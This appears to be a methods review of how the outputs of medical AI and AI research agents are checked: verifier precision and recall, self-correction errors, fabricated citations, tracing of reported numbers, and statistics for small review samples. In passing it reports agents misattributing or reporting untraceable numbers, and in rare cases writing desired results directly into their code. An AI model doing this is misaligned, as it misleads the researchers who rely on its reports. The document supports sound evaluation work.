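| Rewriting introduced an error | 4 | 15 |
| Claim kept despite the objection | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after the last rewrite | 6 | 8 |
| Outcome varied between runs or settings | 2 | 5 |

One in five of these correct claims became an error. The rewriting also weakened 11 of the 18 claims that were correct according to another source.

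The final answers still contained 76 refuted claims. In 27 cases, the original claim had been correct. The other 49 were errors, and the correction itself introduced 17 of them (35%). Another 26 were hallucinations that the rewriting had failed to fix, 3 followed a different version of the guideline, and 3 were other new errors.

False criticism does similar damage when a model reviews its own answers. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of questions in materials science, found that self-correction by five models made 342 answers worse and 233 better. Criticism of something correct caused 69.6% of the changes from a right answer to a wrong one. Self-correction did more harm on easy questions than on hard ones, because more of the models' original answers were right. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, five rounds of feedback from a model lowered average accuracy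 from 41.2% to 38.6%.

Masimov and colleagues conclude that the verifier's reliability limits the system more than the rewriting does. An earlier study of cancer guidelines, *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the rewriting matters too. False alarms led to false statements 0% of the time with GPT-4o, 44% with MedGemma 27B and 50% with Llama 3 70B. Each figure is probably based on about a dozen false alarms at most, so the differences are uncertain.

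Their system retrieved new guideline passages for each fact and used them when rewriting. The instructions that Masimov and colleagues describe mention only the refuted claim and the verifier's reason. Showing the rewriting model the passage and letting it reject the verifier's objection might prevent some of the harm.

In their cancer study, Vladika and colleagues reported harm from correction for whole answers as well as single facts. Checking made 8%, 2% and 6% of answers worse on their three question sets, and improved 20%, 12% and 40%. Masimov and colleagues' table of earlier work incorrectly lists this harm as unmeasured in the study.

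### Combining runs and verifiers

A single run of the cardiology system found 36% to 41% of the 59 known hallucinations on average, depending on the setting. Three runs combined found 71% to 80%. With the section filter, for example, one run found about 24 and three runs found 47. The verifier flagged 27 of these 47 in only one run and 6 in all three.

These recall figures are too high, because the audit covered only questions on which the system had flagged something. The 59 hallucinations are the false claims that at least one setting flagged in at least one run. False claims that the verifier accepted every time are missing from the total. The four settings together caught all 59 because the list includes only claims that at least one of them had flagged.

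The gain from three runs is also hard to interpret. Within a run, all four settings checked the same first draft, but each run seems to have started with a new one. If a false claim appeared only in the second run's draft, the other two runs count as having missed it. Someone who checks one answer three times may therefore gain less than the figures suggest. A better test would keep the draft fixed and repeat only the verification. This would be cheap, since writing, checking and correcting an answer under one setting cost less than two US cents.

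Combining runs also combines their false alarms. The researchers could have reduced these by accepting a flag only if it appeared under at least three of the four settings. That rule would have had a precision of 51% and found 64% of the known hallucinations. Even among claims flagged under all four settings, only 56% were true hallucinations. The same model gave every verdict, so it could repeat a mistake even with different passages. Vladika and colleagues also tried repeated verdicts from one model and found that recall fell.

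Masimov and colleagues next gave GPT-5.4 the same passages and asked it to judge all 606 of the verifier's flags and a sample of 300 claims that the verifier had labelled "supported". The two models agreed on 74.2% of these 906 decisions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.505, which indicates moderate agreement. They agreed on 96% of the "supported" labels but only 63% of the flags.

The second verifier confirmed 234 of the 284 true hallucinations, but it also refuted 113 of the 235 claims that the audit classed as verifier errors. Acting only on flags that both models supported would have raised precision from 47% to 61% but missed 50 of the true hallucinations. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may have repeated its own mistakes when judging them.

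The audit may also have been wrong about some of the 113 claims. The clinical expert, co-author and internist Rufana Baghirli, checked the labels only for the 62 distinct claims that looked like true hallucinations, and moved 3 of them to another category. The paper does not mention a clinical review of the "verifier error" labels. If all 113 claims were hallucinations, the verifier's precision would be 66%. Masimov and colleagues recommend re-examining these cases.

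Agreement between checkers is stronger evidence when they work in different ways. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested whether numbers in papers by AI agents could be traced to the agents' records. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged a number traceable, it was right in 91 of 102 cases. When a rule-based program agreed, the shared judgment was right in 51 of 52 cases. The two together certified only 54% of the traceable numbers, so a person would still have to check the rest.

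### False claims that the verifier accepted

To look for errors among accepted claims, Baghirli reviewed 100 claims labelled "supported" without seeing either model's verdict. These were all 11 claims in the sample of 300 that the second verifier had disputed, plus 89 chosen at random from the other 289. She found 3 errors among the 11 disputed claims and 2 among the other 89.

Masimov and colleagues weighted the two groups by their shares of the sample because the disputed claims were over-represented. The resulting miss rate, the share of accepted claims that are false, was 3.2% (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%). They warn that pooling the groups without weights would overstate the rate roughly threefold. But their figures show 5 errors in 100 claims, so the unweighted rate is 5%, about 1.6 times the weighted estimate.

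All five errors were misstatements rather than inventions. Two answers put the threshold for an atrial high-rate episode at 175 beats per minute instead of 170. One excluded 130 from a blood pressure target range that includes it, another overstated the strength of a guideline recommendation, and another allowed low-risk exercise for too many patients.

Masimov and colleagues recommend sending disputed claims to a person, since these were wrong about 12 times as often as the others. This is a sensible use of an expert's time, but it would leave most of the errors in place because few claims are disputed. By the study's estimates, both models accepted about two thirds of the false accepted claims. That share is very rough because the sample contained only five errors.

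### What the 1.7% leaves out

According to the abstract, the system reduced genuine errors in final answers to 1.7%. This is the share of answers (32 of 1,920) with at least one genuine error that the verifier still marked as refuted when rewriting stopped. It excludes false claims that the verifier had accepted.

A miss rate of 3.2% among 14,274 accepted claims implies about 452 false ones, with an interval from 95 to 963. Even the low end of that interval is nearly twice the 49 genuine errors behind the 1.7%. If no answer contained more than one of the 452, about 24% of the answers would contain a false claim, and the share would be lower if some answers contained several. The reviewed claims came from first drafts, and later rewrites may have changed some of them, although the instructions were to leave accepted text alone.

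The 452 may also be incomplete, because Baghirli reviewed only claims labelled "supported", and claims labelled "unverifiable" stayed in the answers too. The 1.7% may leave out some harmful rewrites. The paper mentions 44 flagged instances in which correction did harm, but only 17 of the errors still flagged in final answers came from correction. The other harmful corrections may have passed the next check.

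The paper also reports that the system cut hallucinated content by "roughly an order of magnitude", from 284 flagged hallucinations to 32 answers with errors. This compares a count of claims with a count of answers. The number of false claims fell from 284 to 49, a factor of about six. Adding the estimated 452 false claims that the checker accepted to both totals gives a fall from 736 to 501, or about a third. The reduction ranges from 19% to 62% across the interval for the checker's miss rate.

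Masimov and colleagues still have a good case that the system helps. It fully corrected 38 of the 59 known hallucinations, and 95 of the 100 accepted claims in the blind review were right. The project, including the second verifier, cost $51.82 in model fees. Corrections removed far more errors than they introduced, so a reader is probably better off with the final answer than with the first draft. But probably more than 1.7% of the answers contain an error.

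The exact rates may not apply to other systems. One clinician confirmed the hallucinations and did the blind review, so the study doesn't measure how often a second clinician would have disagreed. All the questions concern four cardiology guidelines, and both models in the system come from OpenAI. The best retrieval setting also relied on a label linking each question to its guideline section, which an ordinary user would have to supply.

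### Other verifiers compared with people

In the cancer study, human raters confirmed 66%, 100% and 97% of the verifier's flags on the three sets of questions. The verifier's recall was 78%, 47% and 44%. The 100% precision is probably based on few flags, because only about 3% of the 404 facts in that set were hallucinated or inaccurate.

Part of the difference between studies comes from how researchers set up the verifier. When Vladika and colleagues added four worked examples to the verifier's instructions, precision fell from 95% to 61% and recall rose from 44% to 78%. They preferred the higher recall because they expected the rewriting step to filter out false alarms. That expectation was reasonable with GPT-4o, but the cardiology results show that false alarms are dangerous if the rewriting model acts on every objection.

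*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower recall with GPT-5.4 as the verifier. The model checked 225 sentences that clinicians had marked as wrong in answers to questions about mental health and pregnancy. Five clinicians reviewed these sentences again and confirmed factual errors in 86. The verifier found 26% of the errors, with a precision of 56%. Its precision would be lower in ordinary use, where a far smaller share of sentences is wrong.

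A stronger verifier did not solve the problem. Mistral Small 3, an older and smaller model, found 35% of the errors, though the difference from GPT-5.4 could be due to chance. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason did not change recall. Replacing the medical collection with web searches reduced recall to between 15% and 17%.

In one example, GPT-5.4's verdict depended on its source. The claim was that dizziness on standing "is also known as orthostatic hypotension", which a clinician had marked as wrong because the term refers to a measured drop in blood pressure. GPT-5.4 refuted the claim when given passages from a medical reference work, but accepted it when given web results, which included a university hospital's page that treated the two as the same.

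An automated scorer did better in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), where oncologists agreed with it in 228 of 245 judgements, including all 9 in which it had marked an answer incorrect. Nine cases are too few to establish high precision. The ChatDRex test, with ten planted errors, was likewise too small to establish high recall.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) compared statements in hospital summaries with patients' records and agreed with clinicians' final labels up to 92.7% of the time. At least one clinician had labelled most of the statements "supported", so this figure mainly reflects agreement on supported statements. It does not measure how often the system was right to flag a statement.

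Flags can also be more reliable on some subjects than on others. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) had a panel judge the objections that AI systems raised against scientific papers without planted errors. Among the leading systems, 67% of objections to the mathematics in machine-learning papers were false, compared with 30% in astrophysics. For general objections, the rate was 3%. A laboratory that measures only average precision could trust the mathematical flags too much and the general ones too little.

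Masimov and colleagues suggest adding a program that compares numbers and the wording of recommendations, which they estimate would have caught four of the five errors in the blind review. But checkers that use fixed rules also reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training language models, describes an audit of 226,000 answers that such checkers had rejected. It found that 38.5% were correct, and most of these correct answers had been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. A program for guidelines would have to recognise that "at least 170" and "≥170" mean the same thing, or it would send more correct claims to be rewritten.

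## Tracing references and reported numbers to their source

Suppose the agent's report on the six tumour genes cites a 2023 paper for the role of ERBB4 and adds that, in the agent's own analysis, the activity of ERBB4 and KRAS had a correlation of 0.87. The paper may not exist, or it may not cover that role. The 0.87 may be a real result for a different pair of genes. A database search can usually confirm whether the paper exists, but someone has to read it to learn whether it supports the sentence. Only the files from the agent's run can show which analysis produced the correlation.

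### Searching for the cited paper

Programs that check references usually extract the title, look for similar titles in one or more indexes and accept a match if it is close enough. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, used four indexes: PubMed, with about 37 million records; Crossref, with more than 160 million registered identifiers for publications; OpenAlex, with more than 250 million scholarly works; and Google Scholar, which also covers theses, preprints and conference papers.

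A search can miss a real work because the program misread the title, the citing author shortened it or no index covers the journal. Topaz and colleagues give the example of a reference titled "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". No paper has that title, but the reference is probably a careless citation of a real paper about people with intellectual disabilities entering adulthood.

The opposite error occurs when an invented reference finds a match. A program that compares only titles will accept a real title with the wrong authors or year. The indexes also contain some invented works, because Google Scholar can list a work that appears only in other papers' references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a growing number of such entries that they could not link to any real publication. Their own program accepted a reference if Google Scholar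 consistently showed that several papers had cited the same title, so an invented reference that other authors had copied could pass.

A well-known author's name doesn't show that a reference is real, either. When invented references named real scientists, those scientists had on average 68.8% more publications than scientists named in comparable real references.

### Two counts that differ by a factor of 36

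Both teams examined about 2.5 million papers, but their totals are far apart.

| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of papers | PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles | PubMed Central (a 10% sample) and the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN |
| References examined | 97.1 million | 111 million |
| Period | January 2023 to February 2026 | 2020 to 2025 |
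| What they counted | References missing from all four indexes | The rise in unmatched references above the rate before language models |
| Result | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers | An estimated 146,932 references in 2025 alone |

Topaz and colleagues found about 4 fabrications per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. They also report that one paper in 277 contained a fabricated reference in early 2026, or about 36 per 10,000. The 56.9 figure therefore appears to count fabricated references rather than affected papers, with an average of about 1.6 per affected paper.

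The preprint servers explain only part of the difference between the totals. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central accounted for 8,140 of the roughly 12,700 invented references in August 2025. Those 8,140 were 0.27% of the archive's references. Topaz and colleagues' figures for late 2025 imply a rate of about 0.013%, one twentieth as high, in much the same literature.

The main reason is probably that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that PubMed assigns to each paper in its index. A paper that doesn't exist has no such number, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's number or a meaningless one. The researchers excluded the 23% of references without an identifier, which were mostly websites, books and reports but also included any invented references that lacked one.

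The audit also used several filters to avoid wrongly accusing authors. Three reviewers checked 500 entries without seeing the system's verdicts, and the system's precision was 91%. Topaz and colleagues did not measure recall, so the number of fabrications the filters removed is unknown.

Zhao and colleagues measured how many references their program failed to match before language models came into wide use, treated that as the normal error rate, and attributed the later excess to hallucination. If 1.0% of references had gone unmatched before and 1.3% did so afterwards, they would count 0.3% as hallucinated. They did not decide which individual references were invented. This method avoids treating every failed match as a fabrication, but it also counts the effect of any other change that made references harder to match after 2022, such as slower indexing of new papers. A long-running trend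 is an unlikely explanation because the unmatched rate had been fairly stable until late 2022. The total for 2025 assumes that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year.

Neither study shows whether an AI system wrote any particular reference. Practical Neurology reports that Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause and that, besides AI, they considered deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers. Language models are a likely cause of much of the increase that Zhao and colleagues found, but the evidence is indirect. The increase followed the spread of these models and was larger in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing.

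For someone checking a report, how these errors are spread across papers matters more than their total. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 1.4 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.02 points. If one of a paper's 40 references is invented, someone who checks five at random has only a one in eight chance of finding it. Searching for a title is quick, so a checker should do it for every reference.

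References still need to be traced after a paper appears in a journal. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

### A one-year ban for unchecked output

arXiv, which hosts papers in physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields before peer review, now suspends authors over invented references. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the penalty in May 2026. It is a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a language model's output. His examples include hallucinated references and leftover comments from the model, such as a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers.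 In a passage quoted by 404 Media, he wrote that such evidence "means we can't trust anything in the paper".

According to ETV Bharat (2026), a moderator has to flag the submission and a section chair has to confirm the evidence before arXiv imposes a ban, and authors can appeal. After the year-long ban, arXiv will take an author's new papers only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described this condition more mildly to CERN Courier (2026), saying that arXiv would impose it in "a number of cases" and typically lift it after three such papers. The article describes the policy as enforcement of existing rules. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed.

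Requiring incontrovertible evidence is sensible because a failed title search is too weak to justify a ban. Even at the 91% precision of the *Lancet* audit, about one in 11 flagged references would not be fabricated. The policy is also hard to enforce. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references passed arXiv's moderation before the ban, and integrity experts told Times Higher Education (2026) that the new policy may be impossible to police at scale. Gault (2026) reported that by October, arXiv was limiting submissions because its moderators could not keep up with a volume that had doubled in two years.

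### Does the paper support the sentence?

A working link shows that a source exists, but the source may not contain the information. In a study of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, a urological condition, *Prompt matters* separates the two questions. Two reviewers sorted each citation into one of four groups:

- the source is real and contains the information;
- the source is real but does not contain the information;
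- the link leads to a different source from the one cited, but that source contains the information;
- the source is invented and the information is missing.

A title search would accept a real source that lacks the cited information. It could also reject a citation whose link leads to good evidence under a different title.

SourceCheckup is a system that checks whether the sources cited in chatbot answers support the medical statements made there. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, reports that in this work, too, valid links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even from models that retrieved documents before answering. A single unsupported statement is enough to keep a long answer from being "fully supported", so a rate for whole answers can't be compared with a rate for single statements.

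The accuracy of individual citations varies widely. In Hu and colleagues' gene-set study, 22% of the citations lacked clear support. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites the DeepTRACE evaluation, in which the citation accuracy of research agents ranged from 40% to 80%. DeepTRACE included debate-style questions and was not specific to biomedicine, so a laboratory could see quite different rates.

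Rasheed and colleagues blame the way agents search. A retrieval system usually ranks papers by how similar their text is to the claim. A search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" can return a paper that found no effect, because it mentions both the treatment and the symptom. In a chemistry example, the agent ChemCrow planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to real papers on the right topic that had used different catalysts or starting materials.

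To check whether a source supports a claim, a person or a verifier needs the passage the agent relied on. If the agent gives only a title, the checker has to search the whole paper, and a failed search may mean only that the checker missed the passage. Even a passage that supports the claim may be poor evidence for the reader's purpose. For instance, a mouse study can support the statement that a drug shrinks tumours but give a doctor little evidence about patients. *When fluency outpaces provenance* therefore treats a source's suitability, including its study design, date and population, as a separate question.

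### Numbers from the wrong experiment

When an agent runs its own experiments, the evidence for its numbers is in its result files. *Beyond fabrication* traced such numbers in agent-written papers from Into the Unknown, a public benchmark in which agents write follow-ups to 15 recent papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and computational chemistry. Nine agents attempted all 15 tasks, producing 135 submissions. The benchmark's public release includes the agents' code, logs and result files.

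OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged each submission four times, and only 21 of the 135 passed the integrity check. The most common failure was a mismatch between the paper and the code, found in 52% of the checks for it. In 38% of the checks on reported numbers, the numbers could not be traced to recorded results. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but its logs recorded 320. More blatant misconduct, such as writing a desired result directly into the code, was found in about 1% of the checks for it.

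The number of passes depends on the judge. When the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 rejudge 30 of the submissions under a slightly different set-up, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6.

To find out where unsupported numbers came from, the researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they could trace 158 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files but referred only to something else, and 6 did not appear at all. After correcting for having deliberately included extra numbers that an automated checker had approved, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were in the files but referred to something else.

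| What the paper reported | What the number was in the files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The result of the baseline method |
| An average over three runs | The result of a single run, or a different kind of error |
| A multiplier of 1.57 | The duration of a step, 1.57 seconds |

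The researchers conclude that misattribution is a major problem in this benchmark and that numbers with no source are the minority. The examples with the baseline and the single run support this well, because the number in each belongs to a closely related result, but the 1.57 looks more like a coincidence.

Coincidences could account for many of the other matches too. The researchers added 7 to the last decimal place of 1,351 reported numbers, making each one wrong, and 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the agent's files. At that rate, about 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers would have had a match even if the agents had invented them all, and 47 is also how many the study labelled as misattributed. The count alone therefore can't show that the agents copied these numbers from the wrong place, so that conclusion depends on how convincing the individual cases are.

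The six missing numbers are not proof of fabrication either. Some were quoted from earlier papers, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them. These missing numbers differ from the ablation studies that Jr. AI Scientist described but never ran.

A simple search for the number misses most of these errors, whatever their origin. It accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in the other.

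### Checking the context as well as the number

The study's own checker asks whether a number's label in the result files fits the sentence that reports it. It uses fixed rules and no language model:

1. It extracts each number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper, along with the surrounding text. For a number in a table, it takes the row label, column heading and caption. The evaluation covers numbers with at least two significant digits.
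2. It searches the result files for values that round to the reported number. It ignores the agent's code, notes and paper, because a number written there does not prove that an experiment produced it. It also ignores large blocks of raw data.
3. It scores each match by how many words the text around the number shares with the label in the file.
4. It repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, called decoys.
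5. It certifies the number if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

The score is

*s* = *m* / √(*n*·*c*)

where *m* is the number of words that the text and the file label share, *n* is the number of different words in the two together, and *c* is the number of words in the text. If the text has six words and the label has four, and they share three, then *n* is 7 and the score is 3/√42, or 0.46. Long labels full of general terms score lower because they increase *n*.

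One paper reported that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", and this match scored 0.38. The decoy values, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751, all scored lower, so the checker certified the reported number. Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result of a method. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the number. The human labels agreed with both decisions.

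The researchers tested the steps separately on the 211 labelled numbers. The last column below shows how often each version accepted a number that had been deliberately made incorrect.

| Rule | Numbers certified | Of these, traceable | Altered numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number appears anywhere in the result files | 208 | 158 | 87.4% |
| Ignore large blocks of raw data | 206 | 158 | 71.7% |
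| Also require a context score of at least 0.12 | 103 | 95 | 18.9% |
| Also require a higher score than every decoy | 85 | 78 | 1.3% |

The context score removes most of the misattributed numbers. Adding the decoys leaves the share of correct certifications in the labelled sample at 92% and removes 17 correct ones. But the decoys prevent the checker from approving wrong numbers that happen to resemble a real result, which matters more if an agent invents numbers outright.

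The full checker was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it certified (92%, with a 95% interval of 84% to 97%). A certification shows only that the number belongs to the result named in the paper. The experiment may still have been badly designed or run on the wrong data.

### Why "not certified" does not mean "false"

The checker certifies only about 23% of the results in a paper. Of the 126 labelled numbers it left uncertified, 80 were traceable and 46 were not. Treating every uncertified number as false would therefore be wrong in most cases.

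The researchers examined 37 correct numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, the checker found the right entry but scored it just below the 0.12 cutoff, often because one sentence reported several numbers. In 6 cases, a decoy scored just as well because the files contained many similar results. In the other 18, the checker scored a different entry higher, most often a log line or an entry with a vague label.

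A language model can sort the uncertified numbers for human review, but it also accepts unsupported ones, the error the checker was designed to avoid. Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers. The rule-based checker accepted 7 of all 53 unsupported numbers.

The share of numbers that the checker certified also varied by agent. It was 76% for papers by GPT-6 Astra, 63% for those by GPT-5.6 Sol, and only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from just four papers with 113 numbers. The benchmark's judge gave Claude Opus 5.5 an integrity score almost as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers. The judge applied only two or three traceability criteria per paper, so it may have examined the main results and missed problems further down. The researchers treat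 this explanation as a hypothesis because they have not labelled enough of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers to test it.

The labels are a weaker standard than the high agreement between annotators suggests. The annotators, two members of the research team, agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labelled in the final sample. But before agreement was measured, one of them had revised four labels after a consistency review with an AI assistant. In a separate test, the same person relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, and only 75% of the labels stayed the same.

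### Recording the evidence during the run

Much of this tracing would be unnecessary if agents recorded the source of each claim as they wrote it. *Beyond fabrication* recommends clearly labeling the result files and using programs to insert numbers from them directly into the agent's paper. The agent then can't copy a number incorrectly, although the program could still insert the wrong result.

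Rasheed and colleagues propose that every important claim should link to specific evidence, including evidence against it. They point out that an ordinary log is not enough because it lists the searches and programs the agent ran without linking each conclusion to its evidence. They would judge an agent by how many claims have such links, whether the linked evidence supports them, whether the report discloses conflicting evidence, and how much work an audit takes.

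Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system, XCIENTIST, in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*. It keeps a database of methods and findings from nearly 50,000 computer science papers, with the original passages attached. When it proposes a new method, it records the source and purpose of each component. A written contract then specifies the baseline, the changes to test and the files the experiment must produce. One agent does the work, and a separate validator inspects the files before the next stage begins. The system also records failed checks and repairs.

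One of its projects shows why the record must include changes of plan. The task was to improve Graph WaveNet, a traffic forecasting model, by adding corrections to its predictions. The first version replaced the model and performed worse. Later versions restored it and changed only the corrections. Without a record of the change, a reader could easily attribute the first version's result to the originally proposed method.

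The researchers compared XCIENTIST with three other research agents on three computing tasks. They checked whether claims about earlier work matched the sources, whether the described method matched the code, and whether the experiments supported the conclusions. After an initial audit with limited evidence, GPT-6 Astra searched more widely for evidence on the claims that remained unverifiable.

| System | Claims checked | Mismatches in first audit | Unverifiable in first audit | Later supported | Later found to be mismatches | Still unverifiable |
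|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 39 | 8 | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 46 | 10 | 9 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 28 | 16 | 7 |
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 22 | 1 | 3 |

XCIENTIST's clearest advantage is that its claims were easier to check. In the first audit, 7% of them could not be verified, compared with half of the other systems' claims, though most of those turned out to have support. After both audits, confirmed mismatches were about 1% for XCIENTIST and 14% for the other three systems combined.

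That comparison probably exaggerates the difference in accuracy. Each system was judged on its own claims, and XCIENTIST had about three times as many as any other system. If many of those claims were small statements about its own code, they would have been easy to support. People also reviewed 20 selected decisions and changed 6, sometimes because they had found more evidence. The study did not test the database, the component records and the contracts separately, so it can't show which of them helped.

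Good records can also limit what an agent claims. In another project, XCIENTIST developed a memory system for language models that raised a measure of answer quality from 0.306 to 0.391 while using 64% fewer tokens. For some components, the files contained no test of the system without them, so Wang and colleagues credit the gain to the system as a whole without saying which components produced it.

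## How much a small sample of reviewed claims can show

GeneAgent produced verification reports for 15,848 claims, far more than its developers could review by hand. Wang and colleagues drew ten gene sets at random, reviewed the verdicts on the 132 claims from those sets and found 122 of the verdicts correct (92%). This rate may not apply to the whole benchmark or to a new gene list, because chance could have shifted the result considerably in a sample of 132 and the ten gene sets were unlike the rest of the benchmark. The reviewers also did not judge whether the claims themselves were true.

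### The review

For each claim, two annotators read GeneAgent's verdict and the evidence it had fetched. They called the verdict correct if it matched the evidence directly, partially correct if the match required indirect reasoning or extra context, and incorrect if it contradicted the evidence or had no evidence to support it. GeneAgent had labelled 88 of the claims supported, 15 partially supported and 28 refuted, and had given no decision on one.

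NIH (2025) described the annotators as "two human experts" in its announcement, while the 2024 preprint by Wang and colleagues credits the annotation to two of its authors. If the same two people did the check for the published paper, team members were evaluating their own system. NIH also wrote that the 92% looked especially good compared with GPT-4, but the review covered only GeneAgent's verdicts.

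### A range around 92%

Ten other gene sets would have given a somewhat different figure. If the true accuracy were 92.4% and the verdicts were independent, about 95% of samples of 132 verdicts would contain between 116 and 128 correct ones.

A confidence interval works in the other direction, from the sample to the unknown true rate. The method for a 95% interval produces a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The textbook version takes the observed rate *p̂* and the sample size *n* and calculates

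*p̂* ± 1.96·√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*),

which here gives 87.9% to 96.9%. This formula works poorly when the rate is close to 0% or 100%, which is where a good verifier should be. If all 132 verdicts had been correct, it would have given an interval from 100% to 100%, as if 132 claims could prove that the verifier never errs.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It tries every possible true rate *p* and keeps those for which the observed rate would not be surprising, meaning that *p̂* lies within 1.96·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p*. Solving for *p* gives the two ends of the interval:

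[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p̂* = 122/132 and *n* = 132, the top of the fraction is 0.939 ± 0.047 and the bottom is 1.029, so the interval runs from 86.6% to 95.8%. With 132 correct verdicts out of 132, it would run from 97.2% to 100%.

This range corresponds to an error rate of 4.2% to 13.4%, so the highest plausible rate is about three times the lowest. If the whole benchmark resembled the sample, GeneAgent would have given between about 660 and 2,120 wrong verdicts.

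The published paper prints a Wilson interval of 88.5% to 96.9% next to the results of the human check, but this interval is for agreement between the two annotators, who gave the same judgement on 124 of the 132 verdicts (93.9%). A reader who applies it to the 92% will overstate the lower limit by about two percentage points. Two annotators can also agree and both be wrong, and raw agreement includes matches that would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for these chance matches.

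The eight disagreements also add some uncertainty. If all eight disputed verdicts were wrongly counted among the 122 correct ones, the accuracy would be 114 of 132, or 86%.

### Claims from the same gene set

The interval from 86.6% to 95.8% assumes 132 independent verdicts, but the claims came from only ten gene sets. Claims about the same set share genes, and GeneAgent often checks them by sending the same gene symbols to the same databases. If a database returns irrelevant records for one set, several verdicts may be wrong as a result. Another claim about the same gene set therefore adds less information than a claim about a new one.

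The symbol ρ (rho) measures this similarity. At ρ = 0, two verdicts from the same gene set are no more alike than two from different sets. At ρ = 1, the verdicts in a set are either all right or all wrong. The design effect is the factor by which the similarity reduces the information in the sample. For *m* claims per set, it is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With an average of 13.2 claims per set, the design effect is 1 + 12.2ρ. Dividing 132 by the design effect gives the number of independent claims that would carry the same information. This number replaces *n* in the Wilson formula.

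Wang and colleagues do not report ρ. Estimating it requires the number of errors in each gene set, and the supplementary document on the claims and the human check is the place to look for those counts. The table shows how the ten errors might have been distributed and what each pattern would imply, assuming for simplicity that all ten sets had the same number of claims.

| Errors per gene set | ρ (approximate) | Design effect | Equivalent independent claims | 95% interval for accuracy |
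|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and four sets with none | 0 | 1.0 | 132 | 87% to 96% |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 and six sets with none | 0.1 | 2.2 | 59 | 83% to 97% |
| 5, 5 and eight sets with none | 0.3 | 4.7 | 28 | 77% to 98% |
| 10 and nine sets with none | 0.74 | 10.0 | 13 | 67% to 99% |

These patterns leave the observed accuracy at 92% but widen the range of plausible true rates, mostly downwards. If ρ is 0.3, the 132 claims carry about as much information as 28 independent ones, and the true accuracy could be as low as 77%.

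Even these intervals are slightly too narrow. Gene sets with unequal numbers of claims increase the design effect. With only ten sets, the variation between them is also uncertain, so a more cautious calculation uses 2.26 instead of 1.96. At ρ = 0.1, using 2.26 lowers the bottom of the interval from 83% to 81%.

### Too many refuted claims in the sample

The ten gene sets also had an unusual mix of verdicts.

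| GeneAgent's verdict | Share of the 132 reviewed claims | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 67% | 84% |
| Partially supported | 11% | 1% |
| Refuted | 21% | 8% |
| No decision | 1% | 7% |

A random draw of 132 individual claims from the benchmark would include about 11 refuted claims and one or two partially supported ones. The ten gene sets had 28 refuted and 15 partially supported claims. An excess this large suggests that claims with the same verdict tend to come from the same gene sets, or that the source of these ten sets differs from the others. If the verdicts cluster, the errors may well cluster too, which makes ρ = 0 the least plausible row in the earlier table.

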